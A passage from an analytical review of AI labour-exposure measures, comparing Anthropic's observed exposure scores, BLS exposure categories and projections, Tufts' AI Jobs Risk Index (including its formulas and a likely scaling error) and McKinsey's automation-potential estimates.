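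Massenkoff and McCrory emphasize the gap between use and potential. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could theoretically do 94% of the tasks, but observed exposure is 33%. They describe this as Claude covering "just 33% of all tasks", which isn't quite right, because the measure counts augmentative use at half weight. If all the use were augmentative, the tasks with enough Claude use to count would take up 66% of working time.

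The 94%, by contrast, appears to give software-dependent tasks full weight. If those tasks had half weight, an average of 94% would require workers to spend at least 88% of their time on tasks with a score of 1, but GPT-4 gave that score to only 13.5% of all tasks in 2023. The reduced weight for augmentative use could therefore explain up to about half of the gap. At least 28 percentage points would remain, so people could still give Claude a lot of computer work that they don't give it now.

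Massenkoff and McCrory support their measure by comparing it with the BLS employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower. By that rule, an occupation with the programmers' score would grow about 4.5 percentage points less over the decade than one with a score of zero. The theoretical scores alone have no such relationship with projected growth.

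The comparison favors usage data, but not by much. Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship "slight". They also write that past government projections added little to a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Agreement with a forecast is also weaker evidence than agreement with what later happens to jobs.

### The June 2026 edition and the age of the scores

The March scores use Index data from August and November 2025. Until June 2026, each edition of the Index used a seven-day sample, so the ranking appears to be based on two weeks of Claude use.

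In the June edition, Anthropic switched to sampling conversations continuously. In the new data, tax-related conversations were eight times as common around the US tax deadline in mid-April as on an average day in May. Samples from August and November would miss that peak, so some of tax preparers' tasks may have fallen below the threshold.

Anthropic also started to publish monthly figures, which report chat and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, separately from the API. A new classifier labels what each conversation produces, such as a report, an explanation or a piece of code. The company launched a survey of Claude users in April, and the June edition links the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their use.

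Anthropic compared the survey answers with the existing occupation scores and did not publish new scores. It doesn't appear to have published any since, although Massenkoff and McCrory said in March that future updates would include new usage data. Researchers were still using the March file in November 2026, including Mouchel and colleagues and Yu (2026). In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu calls the figures "hybrid exposure scores" and not a measure of use.

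The scores are thus more than a year behind the models and the way people use them. Anthropic describes a shift from conversations toward long tasks that Claude carries out with little supervision, often in Claude Code, its coding tool. People use Claude Code for different tasks, and they also delegate more to it when the task is the same. For example, a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. An update would probably raise the scores of many occupations, because more tasks would pass the threshold and more of the use would count as automated.

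Some of the increase could, however, come from a change in sampling. Anthropic now samples conversations at a higher rate, so if it kept the threshold at 100 uses, tasks would reach it more easily even if nobody changed how they worked. A threshold defined as a share of traffic would avoid this, but rapid growth in one kind of use could then push unrelated tasks below the threshold.

### How far Claude's users resemble the workforce

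The June survey best shows how unusual Claude's users are. About 30% of respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment. Managers make up 23% of respondents and 7% of employment. Only 12% of respondents are women. Transportation, food preparation and construction workers are underrepresented. Anthropic says the survey isn't representative of the general population, and it left out people with fewer than five sessions. However, the share of computer workers in the survey is similar to the share of computer tasks in overall Claude use.

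Use is also concentrated in a few tasks. iAfrica reports that in the November 2025 data, the ten most common tasks made up nearly a quarter of consumer conversations and almost a third of API traffic, and that much of that use was writing and changing code.

The threshold limits this problem, because once a programming task has 100 uses, further coding conversations don't raise its score unless they change the mix. But rarer programming tasks reach the threshold more easily than equally suitable tasks in occupations whose workers seldom use Claude. Lawyers, for instance, may use AI a great deal through specialized legal services that Anthropic can't see. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that people use AI for the work, but a low score is much weaker evidence that they don't. Comparisons between coding and legal jobs are also doubtful.

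Mouchel and colleagues show how much one company's data can change the results. Their own index puts 39.0 million US workers in occupations with exposure above 50%, but the number fell to 30.1 million when they adjusted the index to fit Claude use. Most tasks have a score of zero in Anthropic's file, so the adjustment gave the most weight to whichever of the seven AI models rated tasks lowest. The drop of nearly 9 million workers therefore depends on which tasks appear in Claude's records.

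Massenkoff and McCrory reply that their method can easily include usage data from other sources, but the data behind the published scores still comes only from Claude.

Adding other companies' records wouldn't show who is using the AI, and users' jobs can differ greatly from the tasks they give to Claude. In the survey, managers are 23% of respondents, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude mostly for other tasks. When a manager has Claude analyze sales figures, that adds to the observed exposure of analysts.

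This is partly justified for predicting job losses. If the manager used to ask an analyst for those figures, the analyst's job is the one at risk, and a survey of analysts might not detect that. But the manager may previously have gone without the figures, in which case nobody loses work, and the usage data can't distinguish between the two cases.

They also can't show how much of a task Claude does. Mouchel and colleagues found that, by their index, AI had no way to halve the time for 12% of the tasks with Claude use in their data. Most of these tasks include some drafting or documentation, but most of the time goes to other work. An inspector might have Claude write up a visit that took all morning. If the task passes Anthropic's tests, the whole morning counts toward observed exposure, at half weight or more.

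The survey offers a partial check on both problems because respondents describe their own jobs. They estimated what share of their tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, and their estimates tend to be higher in occupations with higher observed exposure. This supports the ranking, at least among people who use Claude regularly. The estimates are consistently higher than observed exposure. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the survey reached heavier users and because not everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks. The two measures also differ because people can believe AI could do a task they have never given it.

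A survey of workers in general would be a stronger test. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative one that links the use of generative AI to detailed occupations and tasks. Its results don't depend on which company's model people choose, but respondents may misremember or poorly describe what they used it for.

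## The Bureau of Labor Statistics: four categories of relative exposure

BLS combines five outside measures of exposure, using only how each one ranks occupations, and sorts the occupations into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high. This approach is more cautious than Anthropic's, whose scores depend on who uses Claude, or OpenAI's, whose groups depend on a language model's estimates of demand. BLS published the categories on August 27, 2026, with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035.

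BLS calls AI's effect on employment "highly uncertain". People choosing a career still need some idea of where AI might matter, so the agency compares occupations with one another. It does not use the results to make forecasts, and its employment projections are a separate product with a different method.

### Three theoretical sources and two based on use

Three of the sources estimate theoretical exposure: the task scores of Eloundou and colleagues, a similar set by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, and an older measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The other two start from records of AI use: Anthropic's observed exposure and a Microsoft measure based on Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

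| Source | What it covers | Who or what did the rating | Date of the AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Links between 10 uses of AI and the abilities a job requires | Online survey respondents | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could halve the time for a task | People familiar with language models, and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
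| Anthropic | Tasks in work-related Claude use | Claude | 2025, with task scores from 2023 |
| Microsoft | Work activities in Copilot use | Three GPT models | Mostly 2024 |

Microsoft's measure makes up for two weaknesses in Anthropic's. According to BLS, it accounts for how often the AI succeeded and whether the AI did or assisted with at least a moderate part of the activity. But it scores broad activities that many occupations share, which can hide differences between those occupations.

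### From five sources to one category

BLS first converts each source's scores into percentile ranks, because the units are too different to average sensibly. Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their scores, three from human raters and three from GPT-4. Each set of three gives software-dependent tasks no weight, half weight or full weight. BLS ranks the occupations on all six versions and takes the median rank, so the source counts only once.

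With double weight for core tasks, the imaginary clinic assistant's three human-rated scores are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Suppose these correspond to ranks of 0.95, 0.86 and 0.80 (all ranks in this example are invented). The rank can fall as the score rises because few occupations score well when only the unaided model counts, while many do when added software counts in full. If the GPT-4 versions of the scores give ranks of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78, the median of all six ranks is 0.85, halfway between 0.84 and 0.86.

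BLS then calculates one figure for theoretical exposure and one for use:

| Dimension | Invented ranks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Felten 0.60, Eisfeldt 0.78, Eloundou 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Use | Anthropic 0.50, Microsoft 0.70 | 0.60 |

The median of two values is simply their mean, so the figure for use is (0.50 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.60.

In the last step, a clustering algorithm groups occupations whose pairs of figures are close together. BLS doesn't name the algorithm in its description of the method. In k-means, a common one, each group has a center, and an occupation joins the group with the nearest center. If the high group's center were at 0.65 for theory and 0.60 for use, the assistant would be 0.13 away. If the very high group's center were at 0.87 and 0.85, the assistant would be 0.27 away from that one, so the assistant's occupation would have high relative exposure.

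Because the theoretical figure is a median, the measure that differs most from the others has little influence when the other two agree. The median of three numbers can't fall outside the range between any two of them, so the theoretical figure can't fall outside the range between the Eloundou and Eisfeldt ranks. These two sources apply the same test to the same kind of task, so their ranks will often be close together. If the assistant's Felten rank fell from 0.60 to 0.05, the theoretical figure would stay at 0.78. If it rose to 0.99, the figure would reach only 0.85.

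The usage figure has no such protection against an outlier. If the assistant's Microsoft rank fell from 0.70 to 0.10, the usage figure would halve to 0.30. The usage figure is also not fully independent of the theoretical figure, because Anthropic counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues considered feasible.

Ties cause another problem. Occupations with no observed exposure in Anthropic's data employ 30% of workers, and all of them get a rank of 0 because no occupation scores lower. If they also made up 30% of occupations, the lowest-scoring occupation above zero would get a rank of 0.30, which would add 0.15 to its figure for use, even if only one minor task had enough Claude use to count.

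Five sources ranking 831 occupations would give 4,155 ranks, but 211 (5%) were missing, so BLS predicted them from the occupation's ranks in other sources and its broad occupational group. All the missing ranks are in 75 occupations, which lack an average of 2.8 of their five ranks. For many of these occupations, BLS mostly inferred the category from similar jobs.

### Which occupations have very high exposure

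The top category contains 206 of the 831 occupations, about a quarter, according to the technology news site TechInformed. It includes web developers and customer service representatives. The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) also lists software developers, data scientists, management analysts, financial managers, human resources specialists, accountants and market research analysts. At the other end, *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists firefighters, dental hygienists, and maids and housekeeping cleaners as having low exposure. The News International also places physician assistants and optometrists there.

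The count of 206 doesn't show what share of workers has very high exposure, because occupations differ so much in size. Customer service representatives hold nearly 2.7 million jobs, 13 times the average for an occupation.

The top category also combines jobs that OpenAI separates. BLS rates customer service representatives, accountants and personal financial advisers as having very high exposure. OpenAI expects high automation risk for customer service representatives, reorganization for accountants and growth for personal financial advisers. The two classifications are compatible here because BLS measures exposure but not demand or the need for a person.

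### What a relative category leaves out

Because the categories are relative, if AI improved faster at other jobs, an occupation could drop to a lower category in a future edition even though AI had learned to do more of its tasks. Tracking whether exposure is rising across the economy requires the underlying scores.

Ranks also don't show how much occupations differ. Most tasks in Anthropic's file score zero, so an occupation can probably rank in the top half with fairly little recorded use. Two occupations far apart in the ranking may differ by only a few percentage points of task time.

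BLS warns that the categories don't distinguish automation from augmentation. An occupation may have very high exposure because AI replaces its workers or because AI makes them more productive. Anthropic's scores give extra weight to automated use, but the effect of that weighting mostly disappears when BLS converts the scores to ranks and averages them with Microsoft's.

Low exposure doesn't mean a job is safe either. Nordqvist notes that most of the sources concern language models, so the categories reflect exposure to software more than exposure to robots. An AI system could answer a plumber's customers, prepare quotes and schedule visits, but a person still has to fix the pipe. Better robots could change that without changing the scores BLS uses.

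The theoretical sources are based on AI no more advanced than that of mid-2023, and the oldest dates from 2020. AI has since improved more at some tasks than at others, so the sources' age can distort a ranking. BLS notes that most of them exclude image and video generation, so occupations that produce pictures or film may rank too low.

The categories are more useful for deciding which occupations to watch. The California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* describes plans to combine the state's employment data with exposure measures like these. In July the department launched a tracker of unemployment claims among workers in occupations with different levels of AI exposure. Such tracking only requires the ranking to be roughly right, since the claims would show whether exposed workers are losing jobs.

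### Very high exposure and projected growth

In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS expects the number of jobs to grow by 3.5%, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow about twice as fast, by 7.3%. It expects office and administrative support to shrink by 4.0%, losing 752,100 jobs, the most of any major group.

Occupations with very high exposure have widely different projections:

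| Occupation | Exposure category | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | Very high | +34.6% |
| Software developers | Very high | About +10% |
| Web developers | Very high | Nearly +4% |
| Customer service representatives | Very high | −5.3% |
| Physician assistants | Low | +21% |

The percentage for developers is calculated from figures in The News International, which reports 174,700 "job openings" and a total of nearly 1.9 million jobs by 2035. The 174,700 appears to be net growth rather than openings, which are usually much higher because BLS also counts the replacement of people who retire or change occupations. For plumbers, Nordqvist gives about 42,000 openings a year but only 34,500 additional jobs over the decade.

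Growth is common in the top category. The News International reports that more than 100 of the category's 206 occupations, about half, have a median salary of at least $75,000 and should keep growing until 2035. This count excludes any growing occupations that pay less.

BLS has new projections for several occupations that appear in the other publishers' measures. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* shows projected losses of 34.4% for word processors and typists, 25.5% for data-entry keyers and 5.6% for bookkeeping clerks. Customer service has a much smaller percentage loss than data entry, but its projected loss of 141,800 jobs exceeds the 131,800 jobs in the entire data-entry occupation. Employment of user support specialists is projected to fall by 3.5%, even though the computer group as a whole is growing.

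Nordqvist reports projected growth in hands-on jobs of 7% for plumbers, 9% for electricians and 18% for home health and personal care aides. BLS's *Fastest growing occupations* (2026) also lists projected growth of 18% for mental-health counselors, one of OpenAI's examples of jobs that could grow with AI.

AI is only one reason for these changes. TechInformed reports that BLS attributes the decline in data entry to a mix of AI, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text. BLS expects telephone operator jobs to decline by nearly 28% because companies use automated phone systems. For home care aides, the main reason is an aging population.

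### How AI enters the projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its projections on past trends and adjusts them when its staff find a good reason to expect a change. According to BLS slides on the National Academies' website, the staff used exposure scores, first from Felten and colleagues and later from Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to study for AI effects. The projections are therefore not completely independent of the exposure measures. Massenkoff and McCrory cite slightly slower projected growth in more exposed occupations as support for their measure, but part of that pattern could come from the BLS research on AI effects.

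The staff then consider each occupation separately, and they may expect AI to raise or lower demand for it. In its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected AI and other software to reduce the need for insurance claims adjusters, but to increase the need for training specialists because workers would have to learn the new tools. For some personal financial advisers, it expected demand from an aging population to outweigh competition from automated advice. Unlike OpenAI, BLS relies on its own analysts for these judgments, and it publishes their reasons.

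These adjustments are deliberately conservative. BLS assumes technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, BLS would project more output and the same number of jobs. AI could affect industries differently, but the agency says it has no data to estimate those differences and that guessing would be "highly speculative".

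The total of 176.2 million jobs is therefore not evidence against mass unemployment from AI, because the projections assume full employment. Projected growth in a single exposed occupation is somewhat more informative, because it shows that BLS analysts found no convincing reason to expect a decline. But they could have missed one, or the evidence may not exist yet.

BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* argues that the assumption of steady technological progress has generally held up, partly because employers need time to work new technology into their business. But the agency concedes that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before, which is a serious limitation for projections that extend to 2035.

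BLS updates its projections every year, and some changes have been large. In the previous edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) projected 10.1% growth for computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 7.3% now. The group fell from second-fastest growing to fifth. BLS lists it among the areas where it expects most of AI's effects, so AI may explain part of the reduction, but the agency doesn't separate AI from other causes.

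BLS's count of customer service jobs has fallen much faster than it projected. An older edition of its *Customer Service Representatives* projected a 5% decline from 2022 to 2032, or 162,700 jobs out of 2,982,900. By 2025, the count was 2,666,000, a drop of 316,900 in three years and nearly twice the loss projected for the whole decade. AI may not be the main cause, and changes in how BLS surveys or classifies jobs could account for some of the difference. BLS now projects another decline of about 5% over ten years, starting from the lower number.

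## Tufts' American AI Jobs Risk Index: a projection of jobs lost

BLS doesn't turn its exposure categories into forecasts because it considers AI's effect on jobs too uncertain. Digital Planet, the Tufts research group, thinks policymakers need an estimate of job losses anyway. An exposure score shows which jobs AI could affect, but officials who plan retraining or unemployment insurance also need to know how many workers could lose their jobs, and where. Digital Planet wants them to prepare before the losses happen and believes little time is left.

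Tufts' American AI Jobs Risk Index, released in March 2026, estimates how many jobs AI could eliminate. Its median scenario is a loss of 9.3 million jobs in two to five years, about 6% of the 151 million jobs covered. The projected loss ranges from 2.7 million jobs if adoption is slower to 19.5 million if it is faster. Half of the projected losses come from 26 occupations and a quarter from eight, so help would be easier to target if the projections are right.

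### A separate exposure score

Digital Planet also ranks occupations by exposure, but it doesn't use this ranking to calculate job losses. The exposure score combines three older measures: the task scores of Eloundou and colleagues, a 2018 rating of how suitable work activities are for machine learning, and the ability-based measure by Felten and colleagues. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores with the most variation. For occupations with all three scores, the weights are 46%, 36% and 18%. This is a reasonable way to combine three scores into one, but it can't show which is most accurate.

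Web and digital interface designers have the highest exposure, followed by web developers, database architects and computer programmers. Court reporters rank seventh. Writers and authors have the largest projected job losses but aren't among the 20 most exposed occupations. This fits the argument that exposure and job loss are different things, but the two rankings also use different data. The exposure ranking relies on ratings of what AI could do, while the job-loss projection starts from what people use AI for.

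### From AI use to automated tasks

The usage data come from Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Digital Planet groups them by O\*NET's intermediate work activities, broad categories such as "Provide information or assistance to the public".

For Claude, Digital Planet estimates how many US conversations automate each activity and ignores augmentative use. Microsoft's data assign two activities to each Copilot conversation, one for the user's goal and one for what the AI does. Digital Planet multiplies an activity's share of conversations by the AI's success rate and by how much of the activity the AI covered. It does this separately for users' goals and the AI's actions, then keeps the lower result, reasoning that real automation requires both to complete the same goal.

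Digital Planet then combines the Claude and Copilot figures with equal weight and divides the result by the activity's share of all work in the economy. An activity with 2% of AI use and 0.5% of work therefore scores four times as high as one with equal shares of both.

Unlike Anthropic's own measure, the method does not filter for work-related use, so homework essays and personal requests for poems may count as automation of writing. That could help explain why writers and authors rank first here, while computer programmers rank first in Anthropic's measure.

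The combined figures are only relative, so Digital Planet has to assume how much automation they represent. It assumes that AI already does 25% of the most affected tasks and scales the figures for all other tasks to match.

To project future automation, the index moves every task the same distance along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again as it nears 100%. The distance is 5 units in the median scenario, which multiplies each task's odds of automation (the automated share divided by the share people still do) by *e*⁵, or about 148. A task that is 1% automated has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 1.5 to 1, so the task ends up 60% automated. A task at 10% goes to 94%, and one at 25% goes to 98%.

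### From automated tasks to lost jobs

The last part of the calculation comes from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), which compared changes in tasks, wages and employment across about 300 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. It found that employment depends on how many tasks an occupation gains or loses and on whether the change makes the job harder or easier to qualify for.

Their main example is a pair of occupations that lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, so the remaining work required more expertise. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18 after inflation. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, which opened the job to more people. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14 to $12.

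Digital Planet uses two coefficients from this research:

change in log employment = 1.296 × change in task quantity − 0.589 × change in expertise.

The change in task quantity is measured as a proportion of the occupation's tasks, and the change in expertise is measured in standard deviations across occupations. An occupation that loses 10% of its tasks would lose about 12% of its jobs. If its required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, it would lose about 6%.

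Consider the imaginary clinic assistant again, this time with tasks weighted by frequency. Suppose that drug refills make up 30% of the assistant's yearly repetitions, matching records 50% and drawing blood 20%. Suppose also that AI now does 10% of the refills, 1% of the record matching and none of the blood draws. After a step of 5, it does 94%, 60% and 0%, and the share of tasks lost is

0.30 × 0.94 + 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.582.

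Drawing blood now makes up nearly half of the work that is left. If this raises the required expertise by 0.3 standard deviations, the change in log employment is

1.296 × (−0.582) − 0.589 × 0.3 = −0.931.

Employment falls to *e*^(−0.931), or 39%, of its original level, so the projected job loss is 61%. If the remaining work instead required 0.3 standard deviations less expertise, the loss would be 44%.

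### The reduction for physical work

Broad activity categories can make some physical jobs look easier to automate than they are. A bailiff's task of announcing a judge's entrance falls in the same category as writing headlines and captions, so heavy use of AI for captions would raise the projected job losses for bailiffs. Digital Planet corrects for this by reducing the projected losses for physical jobs.

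The index uses five O\*NET ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for general physical activity, handling objects, controlling machines, operating vehicles and time not spent sitting. The highest of the five determines the occupation's physical score, so standing at work can be enough to lower an occupation's projected losses. Digital Planet then sorts occupations into four groups and multiplies their projected losses by 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

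The published formula appears to contain a mistake. To put a rating from 1 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 1, one should subtract 1 and divide by 4. Digital Planet's instructions are to subtract 1 and divide by 5, which gives a maximum of 0.8. As a result, fewer occupations get full protection:

| Multiplier for job loss | Highest physical rating, dividing by 5 | Highest physical rating, dividing by 4 |
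|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 4.75 | Above 4 |
| ⅓ | Above 3.5, up to 4.75 | Above 3, up to 4 |
| ⅔ | Above 2.25, up to 3.5 | Above 2, up to 3 |
| 1 | 2.25 or lower | 2 or lower |

If the clinic assistant's highest rating is 3.4, the published formula reduces the 61% loss to 40%. Dividing by 4 would reduce it to 20%.

The 5 may be only a misprint in the description. If Digital Planet used it in the calculation, the projected losses for many physical jobs are too high, and so is the total of 9.3 million. Correcting it would hardly change the projections for office jobs with low physical ratings, including most of those at the top of the ranking.

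The correction is crude even with the right formula, because a tiny difference in one rating can move an occupation into another group. It also doesn't correct the estimates for desk jobs that share an activity with a heavily automated task. Digital Planet separately sets legislators' losses to zero because market forces don't determine how many legislators there are.

### The occupations with the largest projected losses

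The highest projections are for writing, programming and design. The figures below come from Digital Planet and from Search Engine Journal's *New AI Jobs Index Ranks 784 Occupations By Loss Risk*.

| Occupation | Projected job loss |
|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 57% |
| Computer programmers | 55% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 55% |
| Editors | 54% |
| Web developers | 46% |
| Public relations specialists | 37% |
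| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 35% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 35% |

The 67% figure that circulates for historians is the share of their tasks that AI is expected to automate, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*. It is not a projection of jobs lost. If the expertise their work requires stayed the same and the index made no reduction for physical work, the regression would turn a 67% loss of tasks into a 58% loss of jobs. Writers and authors have the highest projected job loss, at 57%, so the projection for historians must be lower. Either historians' remaining work requires less expertise, or the index lowers their projection because some of their work is physical.

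By industry, the projected losses range from 18% of jobs in information to 0.6% in accommodation and food services. Health care and social assistance would lose only 3.6% of its jobs, but because the industry is so large, that amounts to 819,000 jobs, more than the 522,000 in information.

Digital Planet also projects losses for 530 local areas by applying the same national rates to each area's mix of occupations. San Jose has the highest projected loss of any major metropolitan area, at 9.9%, because so many people there work in software and other vulnerable occupations. The method doesn't account for any difference in risk between a programmer in San Jose and one in Ohio.

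### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Digital Planet describes both the 25% starting point and the step of 5 as parameters that it sets. It doesn't derive either from data. A slightly shorter or longer step makes a large difference for tasks that AI rarely does today:

| Automated now | After a step of 4 | After a step of 5 | After a step of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 13% | 29% |
| 1% | 36% | 60% | 80% |
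| 10% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| 25% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The table also shows that small errors in the usage data can change the projection a lot. With a step of 5, a task that is 0.1% automated but is recorded as 1% is projected to reach 60% instead of 13%. The projection is therefore most sensitive to errors for tasks with little recorded use, where the data are probably least reliable.

Lowering the 25% has a similar effect to shortening the step. If AI does only 12.5% of the most affected tasks today, a task now placed at 1% would start at 0.5% and end at 43%. The scale also depends on the activity with the most AI use relative to its share of work. If that activity is an outlier, perhaps because few people do it at work, the estimates for all other activities will be too low.

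A different step can change how occupations rank. Suppose AI does a quarter of the work in half of an editor's tasks and none in the rest, while it does 1% of every task in a clerk's job. After a step of 4, the editor has lost 47% of the work and the clerk 36%. After a step of 5, the editor has lost 49% and the clerk 60%.

The Fletcher School reports that 33 occupations with 4.9 million workers could lose under 10% or over 40% of their jobs, depending on how quickly AI adoption accelerates. Digital Planet calls these occupations "tipping points" and considers them good targets for early help. But the model's projections are least useful for these occupations, because the two outcomes require very different policies.

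Digital Planet acknowledges that there is no set conversion between units on the curve and calendar time, so the "two to five years" in its findings is a separate judgment. The odds of automation have to grow about 2.7-fold every year if the step takes five years, and about 12-fold every year if it takes two. Digital Planet doesn't give the step lengths behind its low and high scenarios, which makes it hard to judge how likely either one is.

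Digital Planet points out that its total is close to a Goldman Sachs baseline of 6–7% of jobs. But a different step or starting point would have produced a different total, so this agreement is weak evidence that the total is right.

### Applying a regression from past decades to AI

Autor and Thompson's coefficients have a clear advantage over OpenAI's model-generated elasticities because they reflect what happened to employment when real occupations changed. But Autor and Thompson estimated them to answer a different question from Digital Planet's.

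The most serious problem is that Autor and Thompson estimate changes in employment relative to other occupations. A constant in their regression absorbs overall employment growth, and further terms absorb differences between 12 broad occupational groups. Digital Planet keeps only the two coefficients and treats the result as an absolute loss. But if average employment grew by 20%, an occupation that fell 20% behind the average would lose only 4% of its jobs. The regression can help rank occupations, but it can't show how many jobs the whole economy will lose.

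The inputs don't match either. Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and counted the tasks that had been removed or added, while Digital Planet uses the share of yearly task repetitions that AI takes over. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by how rare and specialized the words in a task description are, while Digital Planet predicts it from the description's meaning, using O\*NET's five-level rating of how much preparation each occupation requires. Both are sensible ways to measure expertise, but a coefficient estimated with one may not be right for the other.

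The projected changes are also much larger and faster than many in the historical data. File clerks lost about 13% of their tasks over four decades, while Digital Planet expects historians to lose 67% within a few years. The formula gives odd results for changes this large. With no change in expertise, an occupation that lost all its tasks would still keep 27% of its jobs.

Of the regression's several versions, Digital Planet chose the only one in which both coefficients pass a strict test of statistical significance. It excludes four occupations with exceptionally large declines: telephone operators and three groups of machine operators. Autor and Thompson had reason to exclude them, because these occupations violate their model's assumption that every job contains some tasks that machines can't do. But occupations that automation nearly wiped out may be the most relevant precedents for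 a projection about AI.

The choice of version matters little. An occupation that loses half its tasks, with no change in expertise, would lose 48% of its jobs in the version Digital Planet uses and 51% in the version that includes the four occupations. The statistical uncertainty within the chosen version is far greater. The 95% confidence interval for the task coefficient runs from about 0.35 to 2.25, so the same occupation could lose from 16% to 67% of its jobs. Digital Planet's low and high scenarios do not include this uncertainty.

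The regression also gives every occupation the same average response, so it does not account for differences in demand elasticity, which OpenAI tries to estimate. It does not establish that losing tasks causes employment to fall, because some occupations may have shrunk for other reasons, such as trade, and lost tasks as a result.

Autor and Thompson don't offer a forecast of this kind. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they describe the future as highly uncertain and consider it very difficult to know which occupations will thrive or struggle.

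### New jobs and other omissions

Digital Planet leaves out the jobs that AI might create because it finds the evidence too limited. It notes that the World Economic Forum projects many new jobs, but mostly from employer surveys and estimates about the future rather than from jobs that already exist. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to Digital Planet's own projection, since most of the losses it counts are also estimates. A count of losses alone can't show whether total employment will fall, but it can still be useful, because a laid-off editor needs help even if another company is hiring engineers.

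The omission also affects existing occupations. Autor and Thompson's measure of task quantity includes tasks that occupations gain, whereas Digital Planet counts only the tasks they lose. A programmer who stops writing routine code and starts supervising AI agents would count in its index as having lost work and gained none.

This makes some of Digital Planet's conclusions hard to justify. It tells readers not to believe that AI will simply help people move to higher-value work, but its model can't be used to test that claim because it doesn't include new tasks or new jobs. Digital Planet also says that every additional percentage point of automation will reduce jobs by 0.75 percentage points, which appears to summarize the model's own output. Elsewhere it more carefully calls the results "a structured view of plausible futures, not a forecast."

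The occupations where AI helps workers most, such as writing and programming, also have the highest projected losses. Digital Planet argues that when workers become more productive, companies can produce the same output with fewer people, so they hire fewer, often starting with junior roles. This is plausible where demand is limited. But the augmentation figures come from Claude data, as do many of the inputs to the job-loss projection, so occupations with heavy Claude use would tend to score high on both even if augmentation didn't reduce employment.

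The index doesn't account for licensing rules or union bargaining, although Digital Planet expects both to influence where jobs disappear. It gives the example of radiologists, whom licensing can protect even if AI could do their work. OpenAI's framework does take licensing into account.

The projected income loss of $757 billion a year is the number of jobs lost in each occupation multiplied by median pay. Digital Planet suggests that household income could fall by 2% to 15% across its scenarios, but this would require displaced workers to earn nothing afterwards. The calculation also leaves out changes in pay for workers who keep their jobs, although Autor and Thompson found that pay tends to rise when the remaining work requires more expertise and fall when it requires less.

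Digital Planet plans to update the index regularly and to add job creation to it as the evidence improves. By late November 2026, it did not appear to have released a revised edition, but Maryland was already using the index in its AI Economic Impact Tracker.

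## McKinsey's estimates: hours that could be automated and workers who may have to move

Digital Planet leaves out jobs that AI might create, and its usage data come from software assistants that can't do physical work. McKinsey includes both robots and new jobs. In November 2025 its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimated how many hours of current work machines could do. Then in September 2026 it modeled how fast companies might adopt those machines and where demand for workers might grow.

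McKinsey starts with hours because it expects machines to take over parts of many jobs without eliminating the jobs themselves. Counting hours measures that change even if nobody is laid off.

### Counting the hours

McKinsey calls the share of work hours that existing technology could in principle automate "technical automation potential." To estimate it, Yee and colleagues used O\*NET and BLS data to divide about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities. They then identified the capabilities each activity requires, such as language, logical reasoning, fine motor skills or reading other people's emotions. They compared the level of skill required with what existing technology can do, including technology demonstrated only in a laboratory.

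The hours are paid hours in both full-time and part-time work. The data sources include the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate.

McKinsey calls machines that do physical work "robots" and machines that do nonphysical work "agents". Both terms include technology that doesn't use AI, so ordinary accounting software could count as an agent. The estimate therefore covers more than what AI can do.

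| Type of work | Machines could do | People still needed | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonphysical | 44% (agents) | 21% | 65% |
| Physical | 13% (robots) | 22% | 35% |
| Total | 57% | 43% | 100% |

Machines could do about two thirds of nonphysical work hours but little more than a third of physical ones, because robots still perform poorly at tasks that require dexterity and in unpredictable surroundings.

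If software can authorize refills and match records as well as a person, 80% of the imaginary clinic assistant's hours are automatable. The figure rises to 100% if a laboratory robot has successfully drawn blood, even if no clinic could buy the robot for years.

Many of the 2,000 activities belong to several occupations, so the estimate can miss differences like the one between the casino cage worker and the online merchant.

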